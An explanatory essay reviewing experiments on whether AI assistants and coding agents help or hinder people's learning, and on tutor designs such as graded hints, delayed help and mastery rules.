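An analyst with a broken formula can ask an ordinary assistant to show her the steps for fixing it. She can also paste in the formula, type "fix this" and get a working one back, which is quicker. In some experiments that left this choice to the user, people with an assistant learned less than people without one, and in another they learned more.

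### Developers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 developers who had to learn Trio, a Python library for programs that do other work while they wait, to complete two short tasks. None of them had used it before. The first task was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and the second was to write a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Everyone had short notes on the concepts and could search the web. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and would write the complete solution if asked. All the developers had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

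Developers with the assistant took about 23 minutes, and those without it took about 25. That difference could easily be chance, although four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time and nobody with AI did. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). If the assistant had no effect on learning, a gap at least that large would appear in only about one in a hundred such experiments. With 26 people per group, though, the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

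Shen and Tamkin describe the loss as 17 percent, but about 15 percentage points is a safer description, because their other figures show a gap of 4.15 points out of 27. The 17 is probably the difference between two average percentage scores, one of them slightly too high. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50 and 67 percent in the text of its summary of the study, but about 50 and 65 percent in the chart. The 17 can't be a relative fall, because 4.15 points is nearly a quarter of the comparison group's score.

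The assistant saved little time, partly because some people spent up to 11 of their 35 minutes writing to it. Those who pasted in its code finished fastest. Those who retyped the code by hand took about as long as people without AI and did no better on the quiz than those who pasted, so typing out a solution seems to teach little by itself.

People without AI ran into a median of three errors each, compared with one in the AI group. Some of these errors were instructive. For example, Python prints a warning when a program calls an asynchronous function but never awaits it, and to get rid of the warning a developer has to work out what `await` does. The gap between the groups was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question, but this result fits the worry that an assistant takes away the practice people learn from.

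Secret AI use spoiled the first two pilots. In the first, with 39 people, 35 percent of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, with 107 people, about 25 percent did so despite stricter warnings, and some people also used it for the quiz. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a different recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. In a later pilot with 20 people, the loss on the quiz was 1.7 SD, more than twice the loss in the main study. Shen and Tamkin had expected the estimate from a small pilot to be too high, and had planned the main study for an effect half that size.

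### Six ways of using one assistant

Shen and Tamkin also watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 developers who had the assistant into six patterns of use.

| What the developers did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
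| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The people in the top row of the table started much like those who had the AI write everything, then spent a few minutes asking about the code. If those questions caused the difference between 39 and 86 percent, they were an excellent use of time, but the table alone doesn't establish that they did.

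But the top row covers only two people, and no row covers more than seven. Nobody assigned the developers to a pattern, so their scores may reflect differences between the developers as much as how they used the AI. A developer who already half understands asynchronous programming can ask a good question about it, while one who is lost may only be able to paste in the latest error message. The four people who kept asking the AI to fix their code took 31 minutes on average, which suggests that they were struggling and might have scored badly with any kind of help.

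Combining the rows makes the averages less noisy but doesn't remove this problem. The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69 percent, the twelve in the bottom three about 33 percent, and the people without AI about 65 percent. The top twelve may still have lost something by using the assistant, because they may have been the stronger half of its users, and the stronger half of the comparison group would also have scored well above 65 percent.

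Several participants in the AI group wrote afterwards that they wished they had paid more attention to how Trio works, by reading the generated code or asking for fuller explanations. Some said they had felt "lazy".

### Fractions, reading and giving up

Liu and colleagues ran three online experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants worked on twelve fraction problems, some as simple as 5/6 − 1/3 and others with several steps. Some people had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right.

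The second experiment repeated the first with improvements, and the third used reading practice questions for the SAT, an American college admissions test. The table shows how people did on the last three problems, which nobody had help with.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
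| Fractions, improved version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the loss. To remove people who could not do fractions at all, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with AI could pass that test by copying answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. The weakest participants were therefore dropped from the group without AI but kept in the group with it.

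In the second experiment, everyone took a short pretest before the AI appeared, and the researchers used it to decide whom to exclude, dropping about 12 percent of one group and 13 percent of the other. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar with solutions everyone had already seen, and removed it when they removed the assistant. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6 (d = −0.20, p = 0.019), and the difference in skipping could now be due to chance. This small loss is the better estimate for fractions.

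In the reading experiment, the loss was larger (d = −0.42), and people who had used AI also skipped more often. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since that is too little time to read the text. The result probably has more to do with effort than with competence, because people don't lose the ability to read in ten minutes, and five practice questions can't have taught the comparison group much. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people are used to tasks taking seconds, working alone comes to feel harder.

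Skipping explains at most about half of each gap, even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. Some may also have typed an answer without trying hard. They had little reason to try, since their pay was fixed and mistakes carried no penalty, and they may have been annoyed at losing the assistant. We also don't know whether the effect would have lasted an hour.

After the second fractions experiment, people with AI reported how they had used it.

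| Main use of the assistant | People | Solved alone afterwards | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| To get hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |

People who took hints did about as well as the comparison group, and only those who took answers did clearly worse. The groups had similar pretest scores, but this doesn't rule out the objection that weaker people took answers, because three easy problems could not show who was most able or most willing to try. In the last row, people who ignored the assistant solved 89 percent of the problems, compared with 77 percent for the comparison group. Both groups had practised alone, so the difference probably comes mostly from the people themselves.

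If people who would have scored well anyway tended to ignore the assistant, those who took answers would have scored somewhat lower even without the AI. We can estimate the average harm without comparing people by how they used the assistant. If the offer of AI did not affect the 12 percent who ignored it, the whole 6-point loss came from the other 88 percent, who lost about 7 points each on average. We do not know how that loss divides between people who took answers and people who took hints.

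### Students who learned more with AI

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, by Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes, reports the opposite result. Each of the 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Everyone had an introductory text and the internet. Students in one group could also use any AI tool, and had a ChatGPT account open.

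In the July 2026 version of the paper, students with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards, a gain of 0.27 SD. A week later, on new questions, they were 5.1 points ahead, so about three-quarters of the percentage-point gain had lasted. The 5.1-point lead was also 0.27 SD because scores on the second test were less spread out. Students with access broke the rules more often during the first test, for example by looking things up. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for at most about a third of the gain on that test.

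The essays improved later than the test scores. Essays written with access to AI were hardly better than those written without it. A week later, when everyone wrote a new essay on the same topic without AI, the students who previously had access wrote more clearly (0.30 SD) and kept closer to the question (0.26 SD).

Contractor and Reyes used a language model to sort students by how they used ChatGPT, based on their chat logs. About half of the users worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and about a third had it do the work for them, mostly by having it write text. The table compares each group with students without access to AI, in standard deviations.

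| Use of ChatGPT | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay, same day | Essay, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with it | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Had it do the work | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.02 |

Students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in much better essays on the day, but the advantage had vanished a week later. Those who asked for explanations gained a little at first and more when they later wrote alone. This fits the hopeful prediction, but the first group had only about 35 students and the second 23, and the second group's later gain of 0.22 SD could be chance. The students also chose how to use ChatGPT, just as the developers had chosen how to use their assistant.

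The two groups differ less clearly in their test scores. Even students who had ChatGPT write for them were 0.33 SD ahead on the first test, which is hard to explain if handing over work always prevents learning.

### Talking to the assistant about a board game

In October 2026, Li and colleagues reported two board-game studies in which people who shared their reasoning in the chat later played better alone. The 139 participants in the first study solved an endgame in Connect Four, in which players try to line up four discs. The 111 in the second played Othello, in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. Another 100 people played the same Othello positions without AI.

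In the Othello study, players who asked more often for the best move finished the assisted game with more discs (a correlation of 0.38) but did worse in later games alone (−0.22). Reasoning aloud was unrelated to the assisted result. Players who did well in the assisted game tended to do worse in the later ones.

One player's first message was "Where?!", followed by "now?" four times. This player narrowly won the assisted game with 33 of the 64 discs, then averaged 24 without AI. Another player proposed moves and gave reasons for them, such as that White could not take a certain corner. Only because the player had written this down could the assistant point out that White could take the corner along a diagonal. The player replied that they hadn't realised diagonals counted, and later averaged 36 discs without AI, tying for the best result in the study.

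Reasoning aloud didn't always draw out this kind of help. Some players named a square and asked whether it was any good, and the assistant often responded with the best move. Li and colleagues also tested the effect of wording by rewriting real messages and resending them to the assistant. Rewriting a message as a request for the next move led to more direct answers, while rewriting it as a question about the previous move led the assistant to describe the position more often. This part of the study does show cause and effect, but only for what the assistant wrote, not for what people learned.

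On average, the assistant made people neither better nor worse at the game. Players using it finished with 27 discs, compared with 22 for people playing alone. In later games without AI, the two groups were nearly level. Players who had reasoned aloud in at least 40 percent of their messages did beat the group without AI by 1.8 discs per game. But they may have been unusually thoughtful to begin with, and they were compared with everyone in the group without AI, not just its thoughtful players.

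Li and colleagues tried to check for this. Before the assistant appeared, they recorded whether each player's first move was the best one, how confident the player was in it, and how skilled the player claimed to be. None of these measures was related to reasoning aloud, and adjusting for them hardly changed the results. Prior skill is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a general habit of thinking carefully could still explain both the messages and the later play.

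### When an agent does the whole task

People in these experiments used chat assistants, so they had to ask a question and do something with the reply, whereas a coding agent can edit the files itself. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because people can use agents with less thought.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested something close to this with 54 computer science students. Each student had 50 minutes to build a web game like tic-tac-toe, but with a larger board and two symbols placed per turn. Half of the students, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their code and let them accept or reject the changes. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave at most five lines of generic code at a time, so they had to write or adapt most of the program themselves. Both tools ran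 on GPT-4.1.

The agent's users finished faster and met more of the requirements than the other participants. Everyone then answered twelve questions about their own code, seeing only the lines quoted in a question. Some questions were about which functions the code contained, and others about what would happen if a certain line changed. The researchers gave no warning of the questions, as people at work would get none either. The agent's users scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower than the others.

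Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features to their own game, such as a reset button, using only the restricted chatbot. The former agent users did about as well as the others, but they had started from more complete code. Among people whose starting code was equally good, the former agent users had no advantage. An employer could easily miss a loss of understanding like this at first because the code is good.

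Balepur and colleagues also looked at how people worked with the agent. Seven people accepted its changes one file at a time, and answered 78 percent of the questions correctly. Six who let changes through by simply typing their next request answered 62 percent correctly. The careful reviewers also knew more about web programming beforehand, so the comparison is hardly fair, and even they scored below the average of the chatbot group. Nine people who had translated the requirements into technical terms for the agent scored 74 percent, compared with 65 percent for the 25 who had copied the requirements straight into their prompts. (Many people did both at some point.)

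The six people who asked the agent to explain the code averaged only 64 percent, though the pattern in Shen and Tamkin's table suggests they should have done well. Perhaps they asked because they were already lost, or perhaps they read a summary and felt they understood it. With six people we can't tell, but the result is a reason not to treat a request for an explanation as proof that someone is learning. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) also examines how developers' requests to an agent relate to their understanding, but its sample of ten experienced developers is too small to settle the question.

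*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) provides some evidence on how much people lose with an ordinary chatbot, which the comparison with a restricted one leaves open. Each of the 35 participants (students, academics and professional developers) wrote one short Java program alone and another with a chat assistant. For a third task, they only read the description. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and asked the participants to find them.

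| Code | Errors found | Time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 33 seconds |
| Written with the assistant | 80% | 42 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87 seconds |

The times are averages adjusted for differences such as programming skill. People who had used the chat assistant had times much closer to those of people who had written the code themselves than to those of people unfamiliar with it. The difference between the first two rows is fairly uncertain (p = 0.043 for the times), and memory probably explains part of it. Participants said they had spotted 59 percent of the errors they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34 percent in code written with the assistant.

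The programs were also very small, each a single method, and participants were tested soon after writing them. Several expected the gap to grow with the size of the task. Ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially, including one who saw the tests pass and called the rest "a problem for my future self."

Agents seem to reduce understanding more than chat does, but the two studies used different tasks and measures, so we can't compare the sizes of the losses. Both tested whether people understood code they had just produced, and neither measured the separate skill of writing the next program. Newer agents need less correction than one running on GPT-4.1, so their users would have even less to do and perhaps less to learn from.

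### What could explain the opposite results

The students gained from an assistant similar to the one that harmed the developers; both ran on GPT-4o. The most convincing explanation is that the AI took over different parts of the work in each case. The developers' quiz was largely about understanding and debugging Trio code, and the AI spared them the errors that would have taught them these skills. In the fractions experiments, the AI did the calculations that people later had to do alone. The students were tested on facts and concepts, but the AI mostly took over writing. Students with access spent 12 percent less time on writing and 10 percent more on reading and searching, so the AI freed time for the work that the test measured. This would also explain why students who had ChatGPT write their essays still did better on the first test.

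How much someone learns from reading an explanation also depends on the type of knowledge. A student who reads a clear account of how CRISPR cuts DNA has learned much of what they need to answer questions about it, but one who reads how to work out (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6 still needs practice to do it reliably.

Contractor and Reyes compared their results with those of 13 other randomised experiments on AI and learning, and found an average gain of 0.18 SD. Losses often came from studies in which the AI could do the practice for the learner, such as one that gave school pupils an unrestricted chatbot for mathematics exercises. Having an assistant write the text of her monthly summary would therefore do little harm to the analyst's understanding of formulas, and might even leave her more time to work on them, but having it fix every formula is riskier.

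Time pressure probably made a difference too. Shen and Tamkin told the developers to finish as fast as they could. The students had no such instruction and could not leave early, so they could use any time they saved on writing to learn about the topic. Contractor and Reyes point out that their result is about learning in a fixed amount of time. If people use AI to finish sooner and then do something else, they may learn less overall even if they learn more per minute. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Strömberg and co-authors in which AI raised students' homework scores but lowered their exam results. The losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually quickly and got high marks for it.

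Most workplaces resemble the developers' experiment more than the students'. One employee in Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* research said that when AI produces output quickly, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something."

The students also had a better reason to learn, because every correct answer earned them a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes. Liu and colleagues' participants were paid the same however they did, so they lost no money by skipping a problem. The developers received a flat $150, but according to Anthropic they knew a quiz would follow, so announcing a test may not be enough if people are also told to hurry.

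None of these experiments varied only the time pressure or only the pay, so this account remains a reasonable guess. The studies also differed in their participants, the length of their tests and much else.

### Who asks why

In all of these studies, the people who asked for explanations, took hints or reasoned aloud mostly did well afterwards. Telling everyone to do the same may not produce the same results, because people who do these things by choice may be more curious, more confident or better prepared, and an assistant can't give those qualities to everyone else. In the students' experiment, the gain on the first test was 0.06 SD for the quarter with the lowest SAT scores, compared with 0.40 SD for the second-highest quarter. Free access to an assistant may therefore widen the differences within a team.

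Asking why may help people learn, as well as identify good learners. In the experiment with pictures of meals, Gajos and Mamykina randomly assigned people to see an explanation without an answer, and those people learned more. We don't know whether a hurried junior who has to ask questions would benefit as much as a colleague who wants to ask them.

A firm could test whether this habit causes learning by assigning it at random. It could ask half of its junior developers to stop whenever the assistant writes code for them and ask it one question about the cause or the method, and let the other half work as they like. If Shen and Tamkin's two best performers are any guide, each question would take only a few minutes. If the first group did no better on an unaided test a few months later, the habit would probably be a sign of a good learner rather than a cause of learning.

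## Hints, timing and withheld answers

Under a deadline, many junior developers will not question every piece of code an assistant writes for them, even if their firm tells them to. A designer can instead build the assistant to ask for an attempt first, give a hint rather than an answer, or wait until the user is stuck before helping. The largest experiments on such restrictions took place in schools.

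### Two chatbots in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on set problems, and then they took a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. Practice and exam marks both counted towards students' grades, so they had a reason to hand in correct practice answers however they got them.

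The researchers assigned whole classes to practice with only their textbook and notes, with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, or with a guarded tutor running on the same model.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, includes the tutor's instructions. The tutor had to ask students what they had done so far and where they were stuck, and give no help until they replied. It then had to reveal as little as possible at first and more if they still struggled, but never the full solution. Teachers also supplied the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, with advice on how to respond to them.

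The table gives average marks out of 100, adjusted for differences such as earlier grades.

| Practice with | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Practice marks were 48 percent higher with the plain chatbot than with the textbook alone, and 127 percent higher with the guarded tutor. On the exam, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practiced without AI, a difference of about 0.2 SD. Students who had used the guarded tutor scored about the same as those without AI. The plain chatbot's users didn't think they had done worse, and the tutor's users mistakenly thought they had done better.

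Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the plain chatbot as a crutch and missed the practice. Most often, students just asked it for the answer. The chatbot answered only 51 percent of the practice problems correctly, but its errors don't seem to have caused the harm. When it tended to use a wrong method on a practice problem, its users did no worse than usual on the matching exam problem. They also copied its arithmetic errors about as readily as its errors of method, though the arithmetic errors should have been easier to spot. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, but students who copied from it would miss the same practice.

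### Level with a textbook

The guarded tutor more than doubled students' practice marks, but they did not learn measurably more than students who used a textbook. Its effect on exam scores was plausibly between about −0.11 and +0.08 SD, so any benefit was small.

One explanation, suggested by another research team, is that students lost interest once they realised the tutor would not give them answers. The chat records don't support this well. Students using the tutor sent more messages than those using the plain chatbot, and the number rose from session to session. Another possible explanation lies in the tutor's instructions, which allowed a hint to include the next step. A persistent student could therefore collect most of a solution one step at a time without having to decide what to do next, which they had to do alone on the exam.

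We also can't conclude from the experiment that withholding answers prevented the harm, because the tutor had the teachers' solutions and notes and the plain chatbot didn't. A fair test of withholding would give those to both.

How useful the result is to an employer depends on what staff would otherwise use. Compared with a good manual and no AI, a guarded tutor that performed like this one would not make staff more competent, and someone would have to write its notes. But many staff already have an ordinary chatbot, and the tutor's users scored 5 marks (about 0.18 SD) higher on the exam than the plain chatbot's users.

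### Why a harder path might teach more

In 1994 the psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice harder but improve what people remember later. Examples include spreading practice out and recalling a method from memory instead of rereading it. A difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it.

Manu Kapur, a learning scientist, studied a more extreme arrangement called productive failure. Students might try to invent a way of measuring how consistent a footballer's scoring is, and usually fail, before a teacher explains the standard deviation. The failed attempts help them see what the real method has to do. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which this works only if a consolidation phase follows, where someone compares the attempts with each other or builds the correct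 method from them. An assistant that withholds the answer and never returns to the student's attempt leaves out this phase.

Cognitive forcing is instead meant to stop people from accepting advice without thinking. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and two co-authors made people either decide before seeing an AI's recommendation, wait for it, or click to see it. People followed wrong recommendations less often than when the recommendations simply came with explanations, but they rated the most effective designs lowest. Making people decide first also doesn't guarantee that they learn, as the experiment with pictures of meals showed.

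### An attempt first, or only a wait

The simplest way to prompt an attempt before helping is to ask the analyst, once she has described her problem, what she has tried or what she thinks is wrong. She pastes in her formula and a guess, and the assistant responds to the guess. Answering the question makes her recall what she knows, and it may show that she needs no help.

The best evidence for attempting a problem before getting help comes from an experiment in *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), where AI explanations helped most after an attempt. According to The Hechinger Report, an AI physics tutor at Harvard was also instructed to encourage an attempt and then reveal only one step at a time. Its developer credits such rules for its success, though an evaluation of the whole tutor can't show which rules mattered.

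A program can enforce a wait more easily than a serious attempt, so a designer might use a timer instead. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested a timer with 334 university students in a Berlin laboratory. Everyone had 25 minutes to study an economics text for a test. One group had an AI tutor throughout, another got the tutor after reading alone for ten minutes, and a third had only the text.

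Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than those without it, while those who had to wait for it scored only 0.13 SD higher, which could be chance. The researchers had predicted that the delay would help. The 0.21 SD gap between the two tutor groups is only marginally significant (p = 0.066), so the delay may have done no harm, but there is no sign that it helped. Students with open access began gradually and asked more as they went on, while those who had waited sent a burst of long messages as soon as the chat opened.

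The delayed group also had ten minutes less with the tutor, which could account for the gap by itself. Reading also differs from attempting a problem. A student who gets confused in the second minute and can't ask until the tenth may understand little of what comes between. Delaying help makes more sense when the person has something to work out and could plausibly succeed.

Other devices penalize requests for help. Wu and colleagues, for example, deducted a fraction of a point for each request in their logic puzzles. Help can also arrive automatically after the user has been idle for a set time. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) describes a puzzle experiment in which some people clicked a button for help, while others chose in advance how long they could be idle before it arrived. An idle timer doesn't interrupt someone who is making progress, but it can't distinguish an analyst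 who is thinking from one who is lost.

### When the assistant decides to step in

Some assistants watch the user work and offer help unasked. Language models seem to be poor at judging when to step in. In the main experiment by Teo and colleagues, four models played the teacher on 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. The teacher saw a simulated student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could send at most one message, at any point.

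The models stepped in on 90 percent of problems, after seeing an average of only 18 percent of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 interrupted on 98 percent of problems the student would have solved alone. In mathematics, however, Gemini 3 Flash stepped in on only 37 percent of all problems and 13 percent of those the student would have got right.

On the 30 brain teasers that human volunteers also saw, people stepped in 74 percent of the time and the models 94 percent. People typically waited until they had seen about three-quarters of the reasoning, while the models stepped in after about a quarter. In one puzzle, the word BEETROOT turns into YOURSELF letter by letter, and the answer is "be true to yourself". GPT-5.2 interrupted when the student had barely begun to restate the puzzle, and pointed out that BEETROOT sounds like "be true to". A volunteer who had read the student's whole explanation only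 suggested saying the phrase aloud.

The models' help raised the student's success on the problem at hand. About 25 percent of the interruptions turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 5 percent did the reverse. On new problems that needed the same skill, the student's accuracy changed by −2 points in mathematics, −4 in debugging and +4 in brain teasers, but none of these changes is distinguishable from zero.

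That last result is weak evidence about people. The simulated student was a small language model that could "learn" only from having the earlier conversation in its input. It did no better on new problems after rereading its own earlier work and being told whether it was right, so perhaps no teacher could have helped it. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the study. And an assistant asked every 50 characters whether to intervene may intervene more than it otherwise would.

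In the debugging tests, telling GPT-5.2 to step in only if truly necessary didn't change its behaviour, and neither did telling it to guide the student's own reasoning. But when the models were given the student's complete reasoning and told whether the answer was right, they stepped in on only 54 percent of problems, and on fewer than 3 percent of those the student had solved. An assistant can avoid having to predict failure, which the models did badly, by letting the analyst finish her formula and then checking whether the shares add up to 100 percent.

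### Graded hints

Once a user does need help, the assistant can release it in stages. Suppose the analyst sees that February's shares add up to 112 percent and asks why. The assistant could take up to four steps:

1. Name the decision and say where to look: "Which month's total does the formula in E2 divide by?"
2. Narrow the same question: "When you copied the formula, B2 became D2, but `$B$10` stayed the same. Which dollar sign held the column?"
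3. Show a similar case: "In a tax sheet with a rate at the top of each year's column, `B$1` becomes `C$1` when you copy it one column to the right. What would work here?"
4. Give the answer, `=D2/D$10`, with the reason.

If a learner solves the problem after the second hint, the assistant stops there and starts from the lightest hint again when she next gets stuck.

The fourth step matters because people abandon tutors that never give the answer. Hou and colleagues cite one study in which half of 885 students turned off an assistant's restrictions when they could, and another in which school pupils whose assistant only asked questions went from doing the minimum to refusing to work.

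Hou and colleagues tested a similar ladder with 131 adults, mostly in their early twenties. Participants wrote three short Python programs, using a different AI tutor for each one. The first tutor answered questions and wrote code on request. The second only asked questions, unless the user was giving up or had been stuck for a long time. The third gave graded hints. Each program depended on a few decisions that the task left open, such as whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount. The third tutor gave hints about one decision at a time. If three hints failed, it made that decision itself and left the rest to the user.

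| | Answers at once | Only questions | Graded hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the user per session | 5.0 | 14.0 | 16.8 |
| Sessions in which users asked the tutor to write code | 51% | 24% | 50% |
| Lines of code the tutor wrote per session | 15.4 | 4.5 | 25.3 |
| Effort, rated from 1 to 5 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.44 |
| Frustration, rated from 1 to 5 | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |

Graded hints took about as much effort as questions alone. They caused less frustration than questions alone but more than direct answers. However, when people had to name the most frustrating tutor, they chose the one that gave graded hints as often as the one that only asked questions.

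Surprisingly, the tutor with graded hints (third row) wrote the most code. It waited until the user had decided what the code should do, then wrote it. A designer can therefore separate the work an assistant does from the decisions it leaves to the user. This suits a workplace better than banning answers. The analyst could let the assistant build the whole February sheet, as long as she first says which total each share should use.

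Nobody in this experiment took a test without the tutors, so we don't know whether participants learned anything from the extra effort. The analysis also left out people who didn't finish all three programs, and they may have been the most frustrated.

Other studies of AI hints also don't show whether hints teach more than answers do. In *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025), 41 recent graduates answered about 22 percent more questions while they could see a series of hints, which doesn't show how they would do without them. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a 2024 study of 274 people, measured learning in mathematics and found gains of 17 percent with ChatGPT's help and about 2 percent with none, but the comparison group got no help rather than answers.

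### A check on a fresh problem

A user can accept four hints without learning anything, so the assistant could end by setting a new problem. The analyst might get a sheet with a row for each month, where row 2 has the regional figures in columns B to I and the total in J. To copy a formula across and down, she has to lock the column instead of the row, with `=B2/$J2`. The new problem also makes understanding the earlier hints more useful to her, because copying the earlier answer won't solve it.

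In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with more than 6,000 students aged roughly 11 to 14 in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee. In one class period, the students watched short videos and practised mathematics on a computer. The researchers randomly assigned each student to practise with or without an AI tutor, and with or without a mastery rule, which required three correct answers in a row before a student could move on. A week later, the students took a four-question test.

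All students could see worked solutions after a mistake. After a student's first mistake, the AI tutor instead led them through the solution step by step, and it alternated between the two kinds of help after later mistakes. It also had a "Help me get started" button, which gave students a choice between a correct first step and a plausible wrong one. After each use, the button disappeared until the student had attempted two more questions.

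The mastery rule alone made students practise more but didn't improve their results a week later. On the first exercise, they completed 4.6 more questions and spent 6.7 more minutes, and the share who got three in a row right rose by 29 percentage points. But they got only 1.2 more questions right, which suggests that many were trying again without understanding their mistakes.

The rule is weak because a student with an even chance of answering each question correctly has a 51 percent chance of getting three in a row within ten questions. Requiring five in a row would cut that to 11 percent, but would also hold up students who do understand. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest asking students to explain an error, or checking again after a delay, as possible alternatives.

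Among students under the mastery rule, the AI tutor made the next answer after a mistake correct 8.5 percentage points more often. Students also needed about one fewer attempt to get back to a correct answer, but took 2.9 minutes longer. These figures cover only students who made mistakes, and the tutor affected which students made them, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison of all students.

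The comparison on the test a week later includes everyone who took it. On the question that matched the first exercise, 40.2 percent of students with both the tutor and the rule answered correctly, against 37.0 percent of those with the rule alone. This gain of about three points is only marginally significant (p = 0.065). There was no such difference on a matching question about a topic they hadn't practised, as one would expect if the tutoring caused the gain. The gain is not much smaller than the 4.3 points from practising the first exercise without the tutor or the rule. Without the rule, the tutor made almost no difference.

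The pattern fits the idea that people use explanations when they will soon have to work without help, but the estimate of how much the rule adds to the tutor's effect is imprecise, and one question per exercise is a crude measure. The tutor also left less time for later material. Under the rule, tutor users completed about three fewer questions on the first exercise, and fewer of them finished the second.

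### When to stop helping

Fading is harder for an assistant than giving hints because it requires judging what the user can now do. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) describes this as a problem for human teachers too. But a teacher can watch a student work, while an assistant often has only a few typed words to go on.

Hou and colleagues examined 515 occasions on which their tutor had returned to its lightest hint because the user seemed to have used the previous one. Only 282 of these followed an answer to the tutor's question. Often the user had just fixed the plan or pasted in code. When the user's message was about the decision in question, the tutor later had to give away 29 percent of the decisions still open, compared with 40 percent when the message was about something else. Long explanations were no better a sign than short ones. An assistant should therefore judge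 a reply by whether it addresses the problem, not by its length. This evidence covers only the rest of one session, so it can't show that a user who needed fewer hints will need none in later sessions.

To decide when to give hints, the assistant needs a record that lasts from one task to the next. If the analyst locked the right cell in a spreadsheet formula without a hint in March and April, the assistant could stop offering hints about references, then set her a fresh problem in July to see whether she remembers. If she fails, it would start offering the hints again.

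A tutor can also keep its help constant and change the task. In a school experiment that The Hechinger Report describes, every student had the same AI tutor, which didn't give away answers. Half worked through a fixed series of problems from easy to hard. For the other half, the system adjusted the difficulty of the problems based on the students' performance and chats. One of the researchers says in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* that the second group scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam. A manager can do something similar when assigning reports to juniors, although work doesn't arrive in order of difficulty.

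### A design for the workplace

Kadir (2026), in *LearnAdapt Praxis*, describes a web application for adult workplace training that combines most of these techniques. Learners use it to plan an AI-supported service for an organisation, such as one that handles enquiries about training. A learner first writes a response alone, and the application locks it before making the AI coach available. She then studies course material and writes a specification. The coach is instructed to ask one question at a time, offer at most one piece of help and never write the whole document. After recording how she tested her plan, the learner gets a new scenario, and the application blocks access to both the coach and her earlier work until she submits an answer. A human facilitator reviews the result.

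An employer could use the locked first response and the final scenario almost as tests before and after the training, if the two were equally hard. But Praxis fades its help in only one step, from a coach to no coach, and it doesn't estimate what the learner can do.

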